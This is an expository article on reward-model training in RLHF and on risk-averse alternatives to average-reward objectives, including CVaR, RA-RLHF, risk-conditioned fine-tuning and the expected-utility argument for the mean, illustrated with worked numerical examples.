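# Average reward and rare severe harm in learning from human feedback

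## How models learn from human preferences, and what their objective averages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of what it does. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which outputs they prefer, and developers train the system to score well on that prediction. The method suits tasks whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as giving a tactful answer. It became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, describe RLHF as one case of preference-based learning, the wider class of methods that learn from comparisons between two behaviours, whoever or whatever makes the comparison. They mention driving and healthcare among the other fields where researchers have applied it.

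Almost all of this training aims at a high average score. An average can rise while some rare and severe outcome becomes more likely. Researchers disagree about whether to address this by changing the objective, changing the reward, putting a separate limit on harm, or catching the harm outside training. Much of the dispute depends on what is being averaged.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), divides the method into three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a language model on examples of instructions with good answers and has little to do with preferences. Before this step, the model only continues text, so it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" After it, the model answers questions. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a *policy*, a rule that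 chooses what to do next. A frozen copy of it is used later as the *reference policy*.

In the second step the model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts for this. The choices then have to become numbers, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and takes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

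$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. A response with a lead of 1 point wins about 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 points wins about 95%. Lambert points out that only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary.

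Nobody observes these rewards directly. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it until its numbers fit the recorded choices. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05, and if it scores it 3 points below, the loss is about 3.05. Minimising the average loss over all the comparisons moves the model towards rewards that make people's recorded choices likely. The trained reward model can then score responses that no person has read.

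### What the policy maximises

The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy $\pi$ writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (InstructGPT used 31,000), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so as to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

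The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expectation, the average over endless repetitions. Here the average is over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ and the policy's responses to them.

The second term is a penalty, with strength set by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy. Each response the new policy writes has one probability under that policy and another under the reference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy gives more probability to text that the reference would seldom produce. Developers include the penalty because the reward model approximates people's preferences from limited data. Maximizing its score without a penalty tends to produce text that scores well but that people do not like.

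One can solve this problem exactly on paper. As Lambert derives, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores 2 points higher. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the better response about 7 times as often as the worse one. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is about 55 to 1, and at $\beta = 4$ it is less than 2 to 1. With finite rewards, the worse response becomes rarer as the score gap grows or $\beta$ shrinks, but its probability never reaches zero.

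In practice the algorithm estimates the expectation by sampling a batch of prompts, having the policy answer them, and averaging over the batch. It then makes responses that scored above some baseline more probable and those below it less probable, and repeats the process. The whole objective, including the penalty, is one average, since subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each response's reward and averaging the result gives the formula above. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of objective *risk-neutral*, meaning that it depends only on a policy's average reward, not on how the rewards are spread.

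### What has changed in current training

Developers now get much of the reward from sources other than human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle. Lambert estimates that such a judgement costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisier and AI data more biased. Rewards can also come from a rubric, which is a checklist for a particular prompt. One example, about a museum exhibit, includes the item *Hard rule: exactly five artefacts*. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains models to comment on essays, a model judge marks each rubric item as met or not met, and the weighted marks make up the reward. For mathematics and code, developers can use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. A common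 algorithm for all of these is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Many developers of reasoning models have also switched off the KL penalty. Some pipelines, including Safe RLHF, learn a separate cost model for harm.

The source of the reward has changed more than the objective has. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which uses rubrics to make models more faithful to what an image shows, aims to maximise the expected blended reward. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the same formula for verifiable rewards, with the expectation over prompts and responses. According to *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), rubrics often replace the reward in an otherwise unchanged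 algorithm.

GRPO's updates, however, do not quite follow the plain average, because dividing by the standard deviation biases the estimate (*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, 2025). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived GRPO's objective for rewards that are simply right or wrong. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ correctly. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, maximises the average of $p(x)$ over prompts. An idealised version of GRPO with large groups instead maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p(x)}$, a result that *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also proves.

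The arcsine's slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at a success rate of 1% or 99%. One more percentage point therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt that the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, as on one where it succeeds half the time. This changes how prompts are weighted, but the objective is still an average over them. The weighting doesn't reflect severity, because a right-or-wrong reward gives every wrong answer the same score. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate, and note that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under either.

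Not every method optimizes the average reward. *RiskPO* (2025) describes GRPO and its relatives as "mean-based" and replaces the mean with a measure that weights several regions of the reward distribution separately. It aims to improve reasoning on hard problems, and it reports improvements in mathematics, code and questions about images. Risk measures are therefore already used in language-model training, though not necessarily for safety.

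### Three kinds of chance in one average

An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run of behaviour: a response, a course of treatment, a drive. Lambert writes the probability of an episode $\tau$ as a product,

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken there. Each of the three factors is a separate source of randomness.

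The factor $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting situation, such as a particular user's prompt, a patient or a stretch of road. During the training of a chat assistant, the developers' prompt collection determines these probabilities. A kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 prompts in the collection gets one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average, however common it is among real users.

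The factor $\pi$ describes the policy's behavior. A language model samples its response piece by piece, so the same prompt can get a sound answer one time and a bad one the next. Training can directly change only this factor, because the policy's parameters do not appear in the other two. Calculating how the average changes with those parameters therefore requires differentiating only $\pi$.

The last factor, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, describes how the world responds to an action. For example, a patient might react badly to a drug that helps most people, or another driver might brake. This factor is almost absent in ordinary RLHF for chat, because the response ends the episode and the reward model scores the text before anybody has acted on it. What a user later does with medical advice affects the reward only to the extent that the people who compared the responses considered it. The factor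 is present again when a model uses tools. An agent that searches the web or runs code alternates between its own actions and results that it does not control, and may get a single reward at the end.

(Doubt about whether the reward model is *correct* is a fourth kind of uncertainty, and the average does not run over it. The formula takes the learned reward as given.)

The expectation averages over all three sources of randomness, so very different systems can have the same average. Suppose a good episode earns 1, a harmful one earns −9, and one episode in ten is harmful, so the average is 0. This could happen in three ways. One user in ten might send a kind of prompt that the system always handles harmfully. Every user might face the same one-in-ten chance of a harmful sample, in which case asking again would usually produce a good one. Or the system might give everyone the same sensible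 answer, which circumstances turn harmful one time in ten. The pooled list of rewards is identical in each case, and so is any number computed from that list alone, including the measures of bad outcomes defined below. Telling the cases apart requires holding something fixed, for instance by looking at the rewards for one prompt at a time. Chaudhary and colleagues pool prompts and responses when they select the worst episodes of a batch. The third source plays no part in their experiments, because in plain text generation each new piece of text is added to the text before it.

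### Quantiles, value at risk and CVaR

The *distribution* of a policy's rewards is the full account of which rewards occur and how often. Take ten episodes with these rewards, listed from worst to best:

−10, −2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5

They add up to 15, so the mean is 1.5.

The *quantile* at level $q$, written $Q(q)$, is the smallest reward such that at least a share $q$ of the episodes score at or below it. Here $Q(0.2) = -2$, because two of the ten episodes score −2 or less, and $Q(0.5) = 3$. *Value at risk* at level $\alpha$ is the quantile $Q(\alpha)$ for some small $\alpha$, used as the threshold where the bad *tail* of the distribution begins. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the value at risk is −2.

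*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average reward within that tail. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the tail consists of the two worst episodes, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2} = \frac{(-10) + (-2)}{2} = -6.$$

Value at risk marks where the tail starts but doesn't measure how far down it goes. If the worst episode's reward drops from −10 to −100, value at risk stays at −2, while CVaR falls from −6 to −51. The mean also falls, from 1.5 to −7.5.

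Zhao and colleagues define CVaR by an integral over quantiles,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(q)\, dq,$$

while Chaudhary and colleagues define it as the expected reward given that the reward is no higher than $Q(\alpha)$. For a smooth distribution the two agree. On a short list they can come apart: at $\alpha = 0.25$ the integral takes the two worst episodes and half of the third, which gives −4.6, and the conditional average takes all three, which gives about −3.7. The integral is the safer definition to keep in mind because it always covers exactly the share $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ it covers everything, and CVaR is the ordinary mean.

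Many papers on safety measure costs instead of rewards. High costs are bad, so the relevant tail is the upper one, and CVaR averages the highest costs.

### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR gives equal weight to every episode inside the tail and none to any outside it. A *spectral risk measure* relaxes this. It is a weighted average of all the quantiles,

$$\rho_\phi = \int_0^1 \phi(q)\, Q(q)\, dq,$$

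where the weights $\phi(q)$ are never negative, add up to 1 over the whole range, and never favour a better outcome over a worse one. For rewards this last condition means that $\phi$ may fall or stay level as $q$ goes up, but may not rise. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, state the definition for costs, with the weights running the other way. The mean is the spectral measure with level weights. CVaR is the one whose weight is $1/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$ and zero after it.

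Many measures fall between those two. One gives the worst of the ten episodes a weight of 10/55, the next worst 9/55, and so on down to 1/55 for the best, so every episode counts but worse ones count more. The measures have the following values on the ten rewards above.

| Measure | Which episodes count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | the worst one | −10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | the worst two, equally | −6 |
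| CVaR, α = 0.5 | the worst five, equally | −1.2 |
| Steadily falling weights | all ten, worse ones more | −0.36 |
| Mean (CVaR, α = 1) | all ten, equally | 1.5 |

The mathematics does not determine which row is right. Chittepu and colleagues leave the developer to set the weights according to the use, and a medical system might need a harsher weighting than a general assistant. When an episode has many steps, the developer must also choose whether to apply the measure once to whole-episode rewards (a *static* measure) or at every step (a *nested* one).

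## The view that training should target the worst outcomes

Supporters of this view object that good results can offset terrible ones in an average. An assistant can do slightly better on thousands of ordinary requests, do something disastrous on one, and still earn a higher average reward. Chaudhary and colleagues make the same objection to methods that cap a model's average harmfulness. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management as examples of uses where even a small probability of severe harm may be unacceptable. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk-neutral safety methods offer limited protection against rare catastrophic behaviour.

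Their remedy is to change what training maximises, so that a policy improves its score mainly by improving its worst results.

### Two policies and one rare disaster

Suppose policy A earns a reward of 1.00 in every episode. Policy B earns 1.02 in nearly every episode, but once in 10,000 it earns −100. Over 10,000 episodes, B gains about 200 points on A in the ordinary episodes and loses 101 in the disastrous one, so it finishes about 99 points ahead. B's mean reward is therefore about 1.010, and a method that maximises average reward will pick it over A.

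CVaR can reverse the ranking. For any α of at least 0.0001, the worst share α of B's episodes consists of the disaster and a number of ordinary episodes at 1.02, which gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(B) = 1.02 - \frac{0.010102}{\alpha}.$$

Policy A has a CVaR of 1.00 at every level α, which is higher than policy B's whenever α is below about 0.505. B's CVaR is 0.919 at α = 0.1, roughly 0.01 at α = 0.01, and about −9.1 at α = 0.001.

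The case for A is easiest to accept when the gains and the loss go to different people. An investor who makes the same bet 10,000 times collects all the small gains along with the one large loss. A patient goes through a course of treatment only once. If it harms them, no later episode can make up for it, and slightly better results for 9,999 other patients don't help them.

The formula also shows how much α changes the decision. In this example, CVaR at level α equals the ordinary mean of a policy whose disaster happens 1/α times as often. Setting α to 0.1 treats a one-in-10,000 disaster as a one-in-1,000 disaster, and setting it to 0.001 treats it as one in ten. At α = 0.001, B would have to earn about 12.2 in every ordinary episode to match A's 1.00. At α = 0.0001 or below, no improvement in the ordinary episodes could make B the better choice, a rule few people would accept for a medicine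 that helps almost everyone who takes it.

The plain average would also favour A if the disaster scored below about −199 instead of −100, because B's mean would then drop under 1.00. Someone who finds B unacceptable can therefore conclude either that the objective is wrong or that −100 was the wrong score for the harm. In this example, setting α to 0.5 and doubling the loss have almost the same effect. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a developer can set α or the harm's score more reliably.

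### Training on the worst episodes of each batch

Risk-Averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, changes only which episodes ordinary RLHF trains on. In each round, ordinary RLHF updates the policy on a whole batch of $B$ episodes, one for each prompt. RA-RLHF updates it on only the $B_0$ episodes with the lowest returns. It keeps the KL penalty and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual training algorithm for RLHF at the time.

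The number $B_0$ shrinks as training goes on. For the first $i_0$ rounds it equals the whole batch. After that, in round $i$ of a run of $M$ rounds,

$$B_0 = \Big\lceil B \cdot \max\big(\alpha,\; 1 - K(i - i_0)\big)\Big\rceil, \qquad K = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil \rho M\rceil - i_0},$$

so that $B_0$ falls at a steady rate and reaches $\alpha B$ when a share $\rho$ of the rounds is over. In one experiment the batch held 128 episodes, α was 0.4, and the run lasted 194 rounds. The policy trained on full batches for 30 rounds, then on roughly one episode fewer every two rounds, until only the worst 52 remained. That happened around round 185. Most of the training therefore took place at a milder level of risk aversion than the stated α.

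Chaudhary and colleagues start with full batches so that the policy can first learn from hard prompts it happened to handle well. Early on, the lowest-scoring episodes are nearly all failures. The standard gradient for CVaR gives each episode in the tail a weight equal to its return minus the return at which the tail begins, and this weight is never positive. Training only on these episodes would make bad responses less likely without showing the model what a good one looks like, and a language model can write badly in many ways. For the same reason, Chaudhary and colleagues begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

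They tried the method on three writing tasks. In the first, the model receives the opening of an IMDB film review and has to continue it with positive sentiment. In the second, called Jigsaw after its dataset, the model receives comments from Wikipedia talk pages, many of them abusive, and has to write a non-toxic continuation. The third does the same with text from the web. The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters that was already old in 2024, and a smaller set used GPT-J, with 6 billion. Existing classifiers for sentiment and toxicity supplied the rewards, so no people compared responses.

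One review in the test set calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The model trained with RA-RLHF continued it with "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier scored the opening at −2.99, the RA-RLHF continuation at +0.69, and the continuation from ordinary RLHF at −1.50. With a negative opening like this one, a model succeeds at the task by contradicting the reviewer, which is different from avoiding harm.

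The table gives the results for GPT-2 on the hardest prompts. Higher scores are better except for perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of positive text.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: sentiment | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews: perplexity (lower is better) | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| Wikipedia comments: non-toxicity | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text: non-toxicity | 2.56 | 2.83 |

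Each result averages three training runs with different random seeds. On film reviews the runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF, so the gap of 0.72 is suggestive at best. The Wikipedia result is stronger evidence because the gap of 0.36 is several times the variation between runs. GPT-J also did better with RA-RLHF on the hardest film reviews (−1.11 against −1.51), but this comes from one run that used only 70% of the training data.

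RA-RLHF also achieved a higher average reward over all prompts than ordinary RLHF. The average rose from 1.01 to 1.24 with GPT-J, and from 4.29 to 4.58 with GPT-2 on the web-text task, again in single runs. This is good for the method but fits poorly with the argument behind it, because if ordinary RLHF had found the policy with the best average, no other objective could have beaten it on that measure. Perhaps ordinary RLHF had not finished learning, and there was more to gain from training on the hard prompts. Or RA-RLHF may have gained reward by moving further from the reference policy, which would fit its slightly worse perplexity. On either explanation, the experiment provides little evidence about the choice between A and B, where improving the tail lowers the average.

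This tail was not rare, either. With α at 0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 for Wikipedia comments, it covers a large part of each batch, and the Wikipedia training set was 30% toxic by design. The evaluation was even less suited to detecting rare disasters. For film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues picked the test prompts that scored −2.5 or lower before the model had written anything, then averaged the rewards of the responses to them. That is an ordinary average over difficult prompts, and one terrible response in 10,000 could have as little effect on it as on any other average. In the whole film-review run, a disaster as rare as B's would have occurred two or three times.

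### One model with an adjustable level of caution

A developer who uses RA-RLHF has to fix α before training. Liu and colleagues think this is impractical, since a medical assistant and a creative writing tool need different levels of caution. Their method, risk-conditioned RLHF, trains a single model that takes α as an input along with the prompt. Whoever runs the model can then change α without retraining.

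The objective starts from one prompt $x$ and all the responses $Y$ that the policy might give to it at level α. It takes the CVaR of their rewards, after subtracting the KL penalty, and averages the result over prompts and over the levels used in training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\Big].$$

Here $G$ is the reward minus the penalty. To avoid having to sort responses and cut off the worst ones, Liu and colleagues use a standard formula that turns CVaR into a maximisation over a single number η:

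$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The notation $(\cdot)_+$ means that negative values count as zero. One can think of η as a guess at where the tail begins. The formula takes the average amount by which outcomes fall short of that guess, multiplies it by 1/α, and subtracts it from the guess.

We can check this on the ten rewards used earlier to define CVaR (−10, −2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5). With α = 0.2 and a guess of η = −2, only the −10 falls below η. It does so by 8, an average shortfall of 0.8 over the ten episodes. Multiplying by 1/α = 5 gives 4, and subtracting that from η gives −6. A guess of 2 gives −6.5 and a guess of −5 gives −7.5. No guess gives a higher value than −6, which is the CVaR found earlier by averaging the two worst episodes.

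During training, a second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α. At α = 0.2, each sampled response above the predicted threshold raises it by one unit, and each response below lowers it by four. These changes balance when a fifth of the responses lie below the threshold, as intended. Liu and colleagues prove that the combined procedure converges to a stationary point, but their bound on the threshold's sampling error grows with 1/α², so it weakens quickly as α gets smaller.

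Training on a tail objective strongly affects poor responses but gives no reward for turning a decent response into an excellent one. In the policy's updates, every response above the threshold gets the same credit, however good it is. A response below the threshold loses 1/α points of credit for each point of shortfall, which is ten points when α = 0.1.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of giving α to the model. Writing its value into the prompt worked worst. Adding adjustable parameters to the final layer did better, and adding them to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, did slightly better still. The attention version mixes five small sets of extra parameters in proportions that depend on α. It enlarges the main test model, Pythia-70M, by about 1%.

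The training levels were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests used the levels in between. Besides the tasks on film reviews and toxic web text, another task required the model to avoid harmful responses across 19 categories. The table compares the adjustable model with RA-RLHF models trained at one fixed level. Each entry is a CVaR, averaged over five seeds, and higher is better.

| Model | Harm task, α = 0.2 | Harm task, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
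|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The harm column at α = 0.2 is the best evidence here that the objective matters. A model trained at α = 0.9, close to the ordinary average, scored 5.57 on the worst fifth of outcomes, and one trained at α = 0.1 scored 8.48, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 between seeds. The comparison includes no model trained on the average itself. On film reviews, strict training helped the worst fifth and hurt the broader measure, as expected. But scores on that task varied by about 0.25 between seeds, so the broader measure's drop from 0.89 to 0.79 could easily be noise.

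The benefit of an adjustable α is less clear. On the harm task, the adjustable model beat the model trained at 0.1 by at most 0.06 at any of the four test levels, well within the variation between seeds. The two were also nearly identical on toxic web text. For harm and toxicity, a developer could have trained only at the strictest level. Liu and colleagues justify milder levels on the grounds that excessive caution makes a model less helpful and its writing less varied. But the harm score does not reward helpfulness, so a model would not have lost points for refusing too much.

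Liu and colleagues checked the automatic scores by having another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of responses. On the harm task at α = 0.2, RA-RLHF models trained separately for each level won 56% of comparisons against the adjustable model. A model given the level only in its prompt, with no further training, won about 1%. This makes it less likely that the trained models had just learned to exploit the original scorer. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, and suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. They also report that the adjustable model came close to separately trained ones when they used larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

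### Targets at chosen quantiles

CVaR compresses the whole tail into one number. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment to address problems such as harmful conversations and insecure code. This method instead lets the user specify an improvement at a particular quantile. A user can set several such targets, for more than one reward. The method enforces them by adding to the reward, and the rest of RLHF can stay as it is. In tests on conversation and code generation, Wang and colleagues report that quality at the targeted tails improved greatly while overall performance was maintained.

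The definition of a quantile suggests how an added reward can do this. Suppose a developer wants at most 1% of a model's programs to score below some security level $c$. The fraction of programs that score below $c$ is the average of a quantity that equals 1 for each program below $c$ and 0 for every other program. The developer can therefore add a bonus to the reward for each program that reaches $c$, and raise the bonus until 99% of programs do. Training still maximises an average reward, but the reward now includes the bonus.

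Such a target is easy to explain to a customer or a regulator, and easier to check than a CVaR. But, like value at risk, it doesn't depend on how bad the failures are. Policy B would easily pass a target for the worst 1%, because its disasters make up only 0.01% of episodes and its 1% quantile is 1.02. A developer could set a target at a much lower quantile, but would first need some idea of how rare the disaster is.

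### Hard prompts and unlucky samples

The methods also define the tail differently, and the choice between A and B can depend on the definition. B's disaster might always occur on the same prompt, perhaps a question about a particular combination of drugs, or it might occur by chance on any prompt.

The table applies four measures to B in each case. Policy A scores 1.00 on all of them.

| Measure | One prompt in 10,000 always fails | Every prompt fails once in 10,000 tries |
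|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| CVaR at 0.2, all responses pooled | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| CVaR at 0.2 within each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 1.010 | 0.969 |
| 20% quantile, all responses pooled | 1.02 | 1.02 |

In the third row, which shows the form that Liu and colleagues use, B beats A when the harm is concentrated in one prompt. That prompt has only one outcome, so its CVaR is −100 at every α. The measure then takes a plain average of this −100 and 9,999 values of 1.02, so making α smaller doesn't change the result. The good prompts offset the bad one, which is the same fault that supporters of tail objectives find in the mean.

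RA-RLHF corresponds to the second row because it ranks responses across the batch, although Liu and colleagues write its objective as a CVaR within each prompt. Ranking across the batch focuses training mostly on difficult prompts. An unusually bad response to an easy prompt enters the tail only if it scores below typical responses to the difficult ones, so a modest but needless failure on an innocent question may go uncorrected. A measure taken within each prompt would include that failure.

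Pooling is the better choice for a developer who fears that some group of users or type of request consistently gets bad responses, since the worst share can then come entirely from those users or requests. But pooling requires rewards to be comparable across prompts. The classifiers in the RA-RLHF experiments scored responses to all prompts on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons might not, because people usually compare two responses to the *same* prompt.

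The word "risk" has more than one meaning in this literature. Zhang, Li and colleagues work on a risk-aware form of direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They are concerned with the risk of departing from the reference model's intended behaviour. Controlling that risk is useful, but it is a different goal from preventing the worst outcomes. If the reference model already produces a disaster once in 10,000 responses, a policy can stay very close to it and still produce disasters.

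### Who chooses α

How strict the objective should be is still an open question. Liu and colleagues say that no field using CVaR has a generally accepted procedure for choosing α. Practitioners usually follow regulation or try several values and see how much the answer changes. In energy applications, those values often range from 0.1 down to 0.01. Some behavioural research estimates α from people's actual choices, which might one day give developers of language models a better way to set it than guessing.

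The levels tried so far are mild for harms as rare as those that motivate the work. At α = 0.1, the strictest level Liu and colleagues tested, B's disaster would make up one-thousandth of the tail and ordinary episodes the rest. For the disaster to make up even a tenth of the tail, α would have to be 0.001.

An adjustable α also lets users reduce caution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend that operators restrict users to a validated range of α, log the levels users choose, and keep external safety filters and human oversight in place.

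## The view that the average is right if the reward counts catastrophe properly

In the two-policy example, defenders of the average would lower the disaster's score and keep the mean. They can appeal to a theorem of decision theory, which implies that anyone whose choices under risk meet a few conditions is maximising the average of some quantity.

### The theorem behind the average

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1947, in an appendix to their book on game theory. It concerns choices between gambles, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, in their modern form.

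Completeness requires the chooser to have a view on every pair of gambles, even if the view is indifference. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which rules out cycles. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted. Most of the dispute is about independence. The 1947 appendix did not state it as a separate axiom, as Mongin (2018) notes in *The Allais Paradox*, and it emerged only gradually afterward.

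According to the theorem, a chooser satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ on outcomes makes

$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(B)].$$

The function is unique except for its zero and its unit.

The proof also shows how to measure $u$. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability $p$ at which the chooser is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. That $p$ is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets the chooser replace every outcome in a gamble with its equivalent best-or-worst gamble. This reduces the original gamble to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the original gamble's average utility.

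Suppose a developer would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error to turn an ordinary answer into an excellent one. If the ordinary answer has a utility of 0 and the excellent one has a utility of 1, the developer is indifferent when $0 = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\,u(\text{fatal})$ at $p = 10^{-6}$, so the fatal error has a utility of −999,999. A reward that uses these utilities already includes all of the developer's fear of catastrophe, and applying CVaR to it would count that fear twice. The argument does not depend on later good episodes making up for a bad one, because the expected-utility axioms apply to a single choice.

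A developer can also apply this test in reverse to an existing reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend finding a reward function's indifference points and comparing them with the risks people accept. For example, a hypothetical reward of 1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash gives staying parked the same average as driving with a crash on one trip in 101, a risk no passenger would tolerate. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that most of the reward functions failed their first three checks, which include this one. A defender of the average would say that these rewards need correcting before anyone blames the mean.

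### What CVaR gives up

CVaR breaks independence. Imagine a doctor who ranks treatments by CVaR at α = 0.1. Treatment X does nothing and earns 0. Treatment Y causes a side effect worth −1 in 5% of patients and a benefit worth 1.5 in the rest. The worst tenth of Y's outcomes is half side effects and half benefits, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(X) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(Y) = \frac{0.05(-1) + 0.05(1.5)}{0.1} = 0.25,$$

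and the doctor prescribes Y.

A second patient also has a 5% chance of a complication worth −10, which neither treatment can affect. In the other 95% of cases the treatments work as before. Now

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(X') = \frac{0.05(-10) + 0.05(0)}{0.1} = -5,$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(Y') = \frac{0.05(-10) + 0.0475(-1) + 0.0025(1.5)}{0.1} \approx -5.44,$$

and the doctor prescribes X. Independence forbids this switch, because all that has changed is the addition of the same 5% chance of the same complication to both options. The mean favours Y both times, by 1.38 for the first patient and 1.31 for the second.

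The switch happens because the complication fills half of the tail. The other half now covers only about the worst 5% of the remaining outcomes, and under Y nearly all of those are side effects. Adding a complication that the doctor cannot influence has therefore made the criterion roughly twice as strict about side effects, which she can influence.

CVaR behaves like an expected utility whose utility function changes with the other risks present. Liu and colleagues compute it using a formula with a threshold η. For any fixed η, the formula is the expectation of a utility that rises steeply up to η and is flat above it. The best η is 1.5 for the first patient and 0 for the second, so the doctor values a benefit of 1.5 more than a benefit of 0 for the first patient, but values the two equally for the second.

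For any fixed training problem, there is a reshaped reward whose plain average is highest at the CVaR-optimal policy, so a defender of the average can say that the risk measure was never necessary. But the reshaping depends on η, which nobody knows until they have solved the problem.

### Plans that reverse themselves

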